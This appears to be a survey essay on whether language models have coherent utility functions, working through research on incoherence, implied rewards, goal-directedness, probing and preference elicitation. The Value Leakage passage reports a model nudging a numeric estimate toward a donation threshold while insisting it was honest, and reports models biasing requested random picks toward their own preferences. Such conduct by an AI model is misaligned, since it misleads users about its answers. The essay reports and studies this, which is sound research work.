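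Long tasks also give a model more opportunities to behave inconsistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same problem many times and divided their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. On science questions, software repairs and safety questions, this share rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Among attempts at the same problem, it was also higher for the longer ones, although longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest.

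Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that their technical measure isn't what people normally mean by incoherence. Suppose a model's squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.04. The model varies less, but its error-incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, rises from 25 to 67 per cent. A comment on the post points out that the industry is trying to build agents that stay coherent over longer tasks, which fits badly with the idea that more capable agents are becoming less coherent.

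Random errors are also compatible with a utility function. If an agent thinks four answers are equally likely to be correct, it loses nothing by picking a different one each time. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues more generally that a plausible explanation unrelated to the models would also fit the results. The experiments are useful for studying how models fail on long problems, but they are weak evidence about whether models have stable goals.

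### The reward implied by a policy

There is a formula that seems to extract a reward function directly from a trained model. It applies when training maximises reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here y is a possible answer, r its reward, π the policy and β the strength of the penalty. As with the competing strategies earlier, the best policy multiplies each original probability by an exponential factor:

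$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into J, which gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so J is highest at π*.

We can also run the formula backwards. The difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt is

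$$r(y)-r(y') = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\right]$$

Suppose an answer's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while its only rival's falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The implied reward gap is β(ln 4 + ln 1.5) = β ln 6, or about 1.79β in favour of the first answer. Only the gap is meaningful, because adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the policy unchanged.

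The formula yields such an r for any two policies that give every answer some probability, so the existence of r is little reason to call it the model's utility function. We could add random noise to a model's weights until its answers got worse, and the formula would still produce a reward function for which the damaged model was the best possible compromise. The damaged model would not have been trained on that reward, and the network need not contain anything that computes it.

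The implied reward gap also depends on the reference we choose. If we compare the final probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 with an even split instead of the original model, the gap becomes β ln(2/3), or about −0.41β, so the other answer appears to have the higher reward.

r also doesn't have to match the reward that the grader gave, because it measures how far the policy has moved, whatever the reason. If the grader's rewards for two answers differed by 1 and β was 0.1, fully optimised training would have multiplied the odds of the better answer by about 22,000. If the developers stopped when the odds had risen sixfold, the formula would give a gap of only 0.179.

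Even when training reaches the exact optimum, the policy does not maximise expected r. In the example, if the rival's reward is zero, the mixture of 40 and 60 per cent has a J of 0.41β, compared with −0.51β for always giving the first answer and −0.11β for always giving the rival. The mixture scores higher than either answer alone, which can't happen under von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The KL penalty, which has no counterpart in their theorem, makes variety valuable in itself.

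### Measuring goal-directedness

To go beyond description, researchers need a utility function that predicts behaviour better than chance without simply copying it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build a measure on this idea. They assume that an agent with utility function U chooses action a with probability proportional to

$$e^{\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]}$$

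where a higher κ means that it pursues U more reliably. They choose the κ that predicts the agent's behaviour best, then calculate how much better the prediction is than treating all actions as equally likely.

For example, a mouse can go left or right, and one side has cheese. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has an average log score of

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$$

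A coin flip scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is 0.19. It would be 0.69 if the mouse always found the cheese and zero if it moved at random. Doubling every utility doesn't change these values, because a smaller κ compensates. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also have a goal-directedness of 0.69, since the measure only captures how strongly behaviour depends on the outcome.

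The measure depends heavily on which outcomes the researchers consider. If they allow utility functions over the agent's own actions, every deterministic agent gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. Researchers have to choose an outcome beyond the text, such as whether a program works. A low score may also mean that they chose the wrong outcome.

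In one experiment, an agent moved through a simulated grid with a cliff, and adding more goal squares made its goal easier to reach. The best policy then became less goal-directed towards the official reward, because many other policies also did well. The agent always headed for the nearest goal square, so a utility function that rewarded only the nearest squares predicted its behaviour better than the official reward did. An agent can therefore appear to pursue a narrower goal than the one its designers rewarded, even when it follows the best policy for that reward.

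A weak agent may also fail to reach a goal that it is pursuing as well as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate motivation from ability with the score

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. Averaging 25 measurements would reduce this to 2 per cent. The researchers tested separately how well the model could estimate heights, then simulated the towers it could have built with that skill. The model's score was the height it gained over random towers, divided by the height the simulated towers gained. If random towers averaged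 15 centimetres, the model's towers 17 and the simulated ones 18, the score would be two thirds, or 0.67.

Most of the tested models, which dated from early 2025 or before, did not make full use of their abilities. They often took too few measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the scores are out of date. The method is still useful, but it measures effort towards a goal that the prompt supplies, so a model could score 1 on every task and have no preference about which task it gets.

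Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If two mice compete, one may move away from the cheese as a bluff. An observer then has to model what each mouse believes about the other, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

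These examples show that a score always depends on the goals and setting the observer has in mind. But some of the alternative goals predict different behaviour, and researchers can test those predictions by feeding the mouse first or replacing the cheese with bread, much as the CoinRun researchers moved the coin. A utility function that still predicts behaviour after such changes is more informative than one that fits only the original setting, even if several versions of the goal remain possible.

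### Looking inside the network

If a network represents a goal and acts on it, its internal activity should contain evidence of this. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues showed that a transformer can at least carry out optimisation internally. They gave small transformers a prompt containing pairs of numbers and another number whose partner the transformers had to predict.

Suppose the task is to fit y = wx to N examples, starting from w = 0. One step of gradient descent on half the average squared error gives $w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a new input x is

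$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i x)$$

A simplified attention layer can calculate the same sum. It multiplies the new input $x$ by each earlier input $x_i$ and uses the products to weight the earlier answers $y_i$. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a learning rate of 0.4, the layer predicts (0.4/2) × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained simplified layers behaved almost exactly like one step of gradient descent.

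This is an optimiser inside a trained network, but it only improves a temporary rule for predicting numbers. It doesn't compare outcomes in the world or choose actions to bring them about, so it doesn't give the model a utility function.

Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers to imitate an optimiser, in a task where each output moved a point towards the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Larger models reached lower losses, and their bias shrank faster with size than their variance did, meaning that they learned where to go faster than they learned to move there reliably. The models only had to copy update steps, so their success doesn't show whether they represented the loss.

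Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a represented goal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The model may value keys slightly, or it may have a habit learned from text about games, in which keys usually matter, and its moves alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

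They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. When the model made a wrong move, the move was right for the reconstructed grid 58 per cent of the time. This average is weak evidence by itself, because on an open grid any given move would be right for nearly half of the possible goal positions. But in grids with few walls the figure was between 82 and 88 per cent, which suggests that many of these mistakes came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid.

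Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves. It got the next move right 66 per cent of the time using activity from just after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It got all of the next five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time using activity from before the reasoning, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The model therefore holds some information about its route in advance. Arghal and colleagues also cite studies in which language models selected later words before writing the ones that led up to them.

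A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the model's activity to see if its moves would change. Altering a single layer at the positions where they had decoded the map had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. They leave the causal link between the decoded map and the model's behaviour as an open problem.

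The grid also had only one goal. To represent a utility function, the network would need to assign values to several outcomes and weigh them by their probabilities when choosing. A record of the goal's location, even one that controls the network's moves, could be part of such a system or of a much simpler routine for reaching a marked square.

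## What do tests of language models' preferences find?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a questionnaire to test how language models weigh 500 outcomes against one another, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They concluded that the models have value systems, and that these become more coherent as models get larger.

### From choices to utilities

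Each prompt describes two outcomes, labelled A and B, asks which the model would prefer, and tells it to answer with one letter. The program asks every question ten times in each order. To turn the answers into utilities, the researchers assume that each outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the model picks whichever outcome comes out higher. This is a random-utility model, and it gives

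$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z.

Suppose every variance is ½, so the denominator is 1. Suppose also that a model chooses $5,000 over a kayak in 14 of 20 answers, and the kayak over a coffee mug in 16 of 20. Since Φ(0.52) is 0.70 and Φ(0.84) is 0.80, we can give the mug a utility of 0, the kayak 0.84 and the money 1.37. With these utilities, the model should choose the money over the mug 91 per cent of the time. If it does so in 18 of 20 answers, one set of utilities fits all three comparisons.

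Now suppose the model chooses the mug over the money in 14 of 20 answers. It then prefers the money to the kayak, the kayak to the mug, and the mug to the money, and no three utilities can reproduce this cycle. A least-squares fit puts the three utilities within about 0.2 of one another and predicts that every choice is close to even. If a model picked the winner of each pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triples would be cycles.

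The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers asked about 8,965 of them, used the answers to fit a mean and a variance for each outcome, then predicted the answers for other pairs. The test therefore bears on the predictive reading of "has a utility function" as well as the descriptive one, at least for questions of the same kind.

### Larger models fit better

The paper's main text gives the number of models as 23, while its appendix lists 33. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the more common answer in 92.0 per cent of new pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. The fit tended to be better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general ability (correlation 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples were cycles.

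Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' preferences follow expected utility by asking about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If $100 has a utility of 1.2 and nothing has −0.4, the lottery should have a utility of 0.4. The average gap between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility shrank as models became more capable (a correlation of −0.87 with MMLU scores). The gap also shrank with capability when the prompt gave no probabilities and the model had to judge how likely an event was.

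Another test measured whether models value things as means to an end. In one of 20 scenarios, Bob has a 70 per cent chance of promotion if he works hard and 20 per cent if he doesn't. If he isn't promoted, he burns out. If promotion is worth 1 and burning out 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. More capable models came closer to this pattern, with a correlation of −0.56 between error and MMLU score. When the probabilities were unrealistic, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the errors were much larger and were no smaller in more capable models. The models may therefore have relied more on general knowledge of what leads to what than on calculating from the probabilities they were given.

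The researchers also looked for utilities inside the networks. In small Llama models, simple probes of internal activity predicted preferences barely better than chance, but in a 70-billion-parameter model the probes did almost as well as the fitted utilities. This is evidence that the larger network represents utilities, but not that it acts on them, as with the decoded map of the grid.

The most widely discussed result concerns the value of lives. For each country, the researchers fitted the utility of saving N lives with the curve

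$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

and worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Such ratios can exaggerate a weak preference. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^((gap in b)/a). With the variances used above, a gap of 0.46 means the model would choose one country over the other 68 per cent of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. If a is 1, this gap gives an exchange rate of 1.6 to 1. If a is 0.2, meaning the model responds only weakly to the number of lives, the same gap gives 10 to 1.

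### Indifference, order and wording

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives from 11 countries on two rating scales. The four-point scale had no neutral answer, so GPT-4o could not say that the lives were equally valuable, and some countries came out ahead of others. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

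Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked outright. They think forced choices uncover a ranking that the model would otherwise deny, while Khan and colleagues think the format of the question creates the ranking. Both views predict the same answers on both scales, so the experiment can't show which is right. It does show that the ranking doesn't predict GPT-4o's answers when it can choose a neutral one. Researchers would have to watch a model allocate something scarce to find out whether the ranking matters.

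Neutral answers are common in other models too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends", and they chose one of these for between 48.2 and 100 per cent of questions about their general preferences. "Depends" need not mean indifference, since it could reflect a preferential gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. A forced-choice questionnaire turns both kinds of answer into a number near the middle of the scale, which makes preferences look complete when they may not be.

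Models also favour options in certain positions. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it always answered "A", whichever outcome was labelled A. It had a clear preference when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A", and they found that utilities fit much better after averaging over both orders of the options.

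But a fixed bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern if it were stronger than the model's preference. Suppose the bias adds 1 to the log-odds of answering "A", and a preference for the car shifts them by 0.3 towards the car. The log-odds of "A" are 1.3 when the car comes first and 0.7 when the money does, so the model usually answers "A" in both orders although it slightly prefers the car. Averaging over the two orders removes the bias whether or not the model has a preference, so the improved fit supports averaging but doesn't show that the model was indifferent.

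Other changes to the prompt had little effect in the original study. GPT-4o's utilities correlated highly across seven languages, and with different option labels, typing errors or long passages of unrelated software code. Khan and colleagues found much less stability when they gave five models an opinion survey. Listing the answers in reverse, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. The two findings are compatible because utilities for a list that includes both asteroid impacts and kayaks can correlate highly even if many close choices change, whereas opinion surveys consist largely of close choices.

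### More of a good thing

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether preferences extend sensibly to new outcomes. The researchers took 100 outcomes from the original list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, versions of a medical outcome might range from a drug that eases symptoms to a complete cure. Each version was compared with the same 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers the drug to a new library, it should also prefer the cure to the library.

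The models ranked the seven versions correctly 97.3 per cent of the time when they compared them directly. When they compared the versions with an outside outcome instead, the share of choices that the versions won rose or stayed level at every step of the series in only 59.5 per cent of cases. GPT-5.4 was less coherent than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Letting the model reason first raised the score by 17 to 33 percentage points in the three GPT-5.4 models, but lowered it from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent in GLM-4.5.

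This test is strict because a series has six steps and fails if any one goes down. If each step had an independent 8 per cent chance of going wrong, only 61 per cent of series would pass. An overall score near 60 per cent is therefore compatible with fitted utilities that predict about 92 per cent of single choices. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a version's place in the series helped to predict new choices in about 95 per cent of series. Their results count against the claim that a fixed ranking describes these models' choices exactly, but count less against the claim that a utility function predicts the choices approximately.

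### Budgets and portfolios

Economists were testing whether people's choices are consistent long before language models existed. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common test, in which the subject divides 100 points between two accounts in each of 25 rounds. The exchange rate between points and money changes each round. In the version about risk, a random draw decides which account pays out.

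Suppose a subject has 100 points to spend in each of two rounds. In the first, a dollar in account X costs one point and a dollar in account Y costs two, and the subject buys $20 in X and $40 in Y. In the second, the prices are reversed, and the subject buys $40 in X and $20 in Y. Each purchase uses all 100 points, but the other round's purchase would have cost only 80. The subject therefore chose each purchase over the other when the other was cheaper, which violates the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, Afriat proved in 1967 that a well-behaved utility function can explain a finite set of such choices if and only if they satisfy GARP. An efficiency index measures how close a subject comes to satisfying it, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. The index is 0.8 in this example because the contradiction disappears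 if we ignore alternatives that would have saved up to 20 per cent of the budget.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave such tasks to GPT-3.5, covering risk, time, food and sharing with others. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the model's average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. This was an early sign that a utility function could describe a language model's choices. However, a program that always puts 50 points in each account also satisfies GARP perfectly, because it behaves as if it were maximising the product of the two amounts. The tasks also involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets.

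Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 newer models on investments with different average returns and risks. Every model avoided options that were worse in both respects. Eleven of the 12 had transitive preferences in at least 95 per cent of the triples that could test this, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had them in 86 per cent. A simple formula described their choices fairly well:

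$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

Here μ is the average return, σ the standard deviation and β the aversion to risk. The estimates of β ran from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Suppose a safe investment has an average return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one has 12 and 30. With a β of 0.003, the risky investment scores 8.9 and the safe one 4.6. With a β of 0.011, the risky investment scores 0.5 and the safe one 3.6. The formula therefore predicts how each model would choose between new investments, and its predictions differ between models.

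The models did worst when an irrelevant option was added. If a model chooses A over B by 60 to 40, adding an option C that is clearly worse than both should not change those odds. On an index where 1 means that the odds never changed, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. The order of their preferences was fairly stable, but the strength of those preferences varied. This variation matters most when two options are close.

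Buchanan and Foster also show that a model's next-token scores are mathematically equivalent to utilities with random noise added. This is true of any model that turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, so the equivalence alone is only a description. A substantive claim about a model's preferences also requires the tests of consistency.

### Will a model work for what it prefers?

All these results come from asking models to choose between options on a list. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the preferences affect how well a model works. They first repeated the forced-choice questionnaire with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt said that if the text won a competition,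 a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

Other language models judged the texts in pairs without knowing which was which. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote the texts could have done better, because urging them to try hard produced the better text 76.8 per cent of the time. The sponsor still had some effect, since texts written for a sponsor that was going to fund something harmful won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with texts that had no sponsor.

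This is the clearest evidence against extending the predictive reading beyond the questionnaire. But many of the low-ranked outcomes were still good, such as saving lives in a country the model ranked low, so the difference in incentive may have been small. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

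Preferences can also affect answers that are supposed to be neutral. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that helped the good cause. In one case, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million, moved to 52.6, 48 and then 41 million, and finally answered 36 million, while repeatedly stating that its estimate was honest.

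In another test, the researchers asked models which leisure activities they preferred. In separate conversations, they asked the models to choose at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred. Their preferences from one setting thus predicted their behaviour in another, even though the user had asked for a random choice. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

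That last result seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's. One possible explanation is that the estimate, the pick and the transfer each bring about the outcome directly, whereas a better essay only improves the odds of winning a competition. If so, models' preferences affect which answer they choose more than how hard they try in general. Betley and colleagues found biases that were often small, and they do not claim that models pursue the same values in every context.

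A preference is more informative if it persists when the preferred option costs more. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Claude models could visit four rooms containing letters on different themes. Claude Sonnet 4 chose its favourite theme 55 per cent of the time when all the rooms were free, but only 28 per cent of the time when that room cost ten times as many coins as the room with its least favourite theme. For Claude Opus 4, the figure fell only from 42 to 36 per cent. Both models seem to have traded content against coins, but the experiment can't establish that they valued the coins, because they may have been following a habit of saving money.

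### Do preferences carry over to other situations and roles?

Economists distinguish stated preferences from revealed ones. For language models, *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines stated preferences as the principles a model gives when asked general questions, and revealed preferences as the pattern of its decisions in concrete situations. Mazeika and colleagues say their method mainly measures stated preferences.

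Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds directly. They gave models 15 standard tests of concern for oneself, other people, equality and the environment. The models also played three games in which these aims conflict, such as sharing a resource that can run out. Preferences measured by the tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but utilities fitted to one game helped predict play in the others.

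To fit the game data, Abels and colleagues had to separate what a model values from how well it plans. Suppose a player can take 5 points now, or 3 now and 3 later. If it counts later points at a fraction δ of their value, it will choose the second option only when 3 + 3δ is more than 5, so δ has to be above two thirds. A player that takes the 5 may be greedy, or it may give little weight to the next round. The researchers estimated δ together with the model's preferences and its tendencies to repeat earlier moves and to act at random. Their result supports the predictive reading for utilities estimated from behaviour in games, and weakens it for utilities estimated from questionnaires.

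Expected utility also depends on beliefs. If a treatment always lowers utility by 3 but adds 10 when the patient is ill, a maximiser should give it whenever the probability of illness is above 30 per cent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a single belief for each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict its other answers. The predictions were weak for less capable models. More capable models came closer to acting exactly when the belief passed a threshold, as a maximiser would.

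Models' choices still depend heavily on context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), describing a purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one made models about three and a half times as likely to choose a premium product. That may be reasonable, since a treat has a different purpose. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised premium choices by 36 per cent, which is harder to justify. People show similar effects. A utility function that covers only the product and its price would not account for either effect.

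The role a model plays can change its preferences too. Khan and colleagues asked models to judge job applicants' cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and the style of letter the models preferred changed with the role. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model that it was an economist or a biotechnology expert made its budget choices much less consistent. Abels and colleagues gave models 24 characters with different priorities. The utilities they inferred from the games broadly matched the instructions, though how closely depended on the model, the game and the priority. A fitted utility function may therefore describe a model only in a particular role, and may have to be fitted again if the prompt changes.
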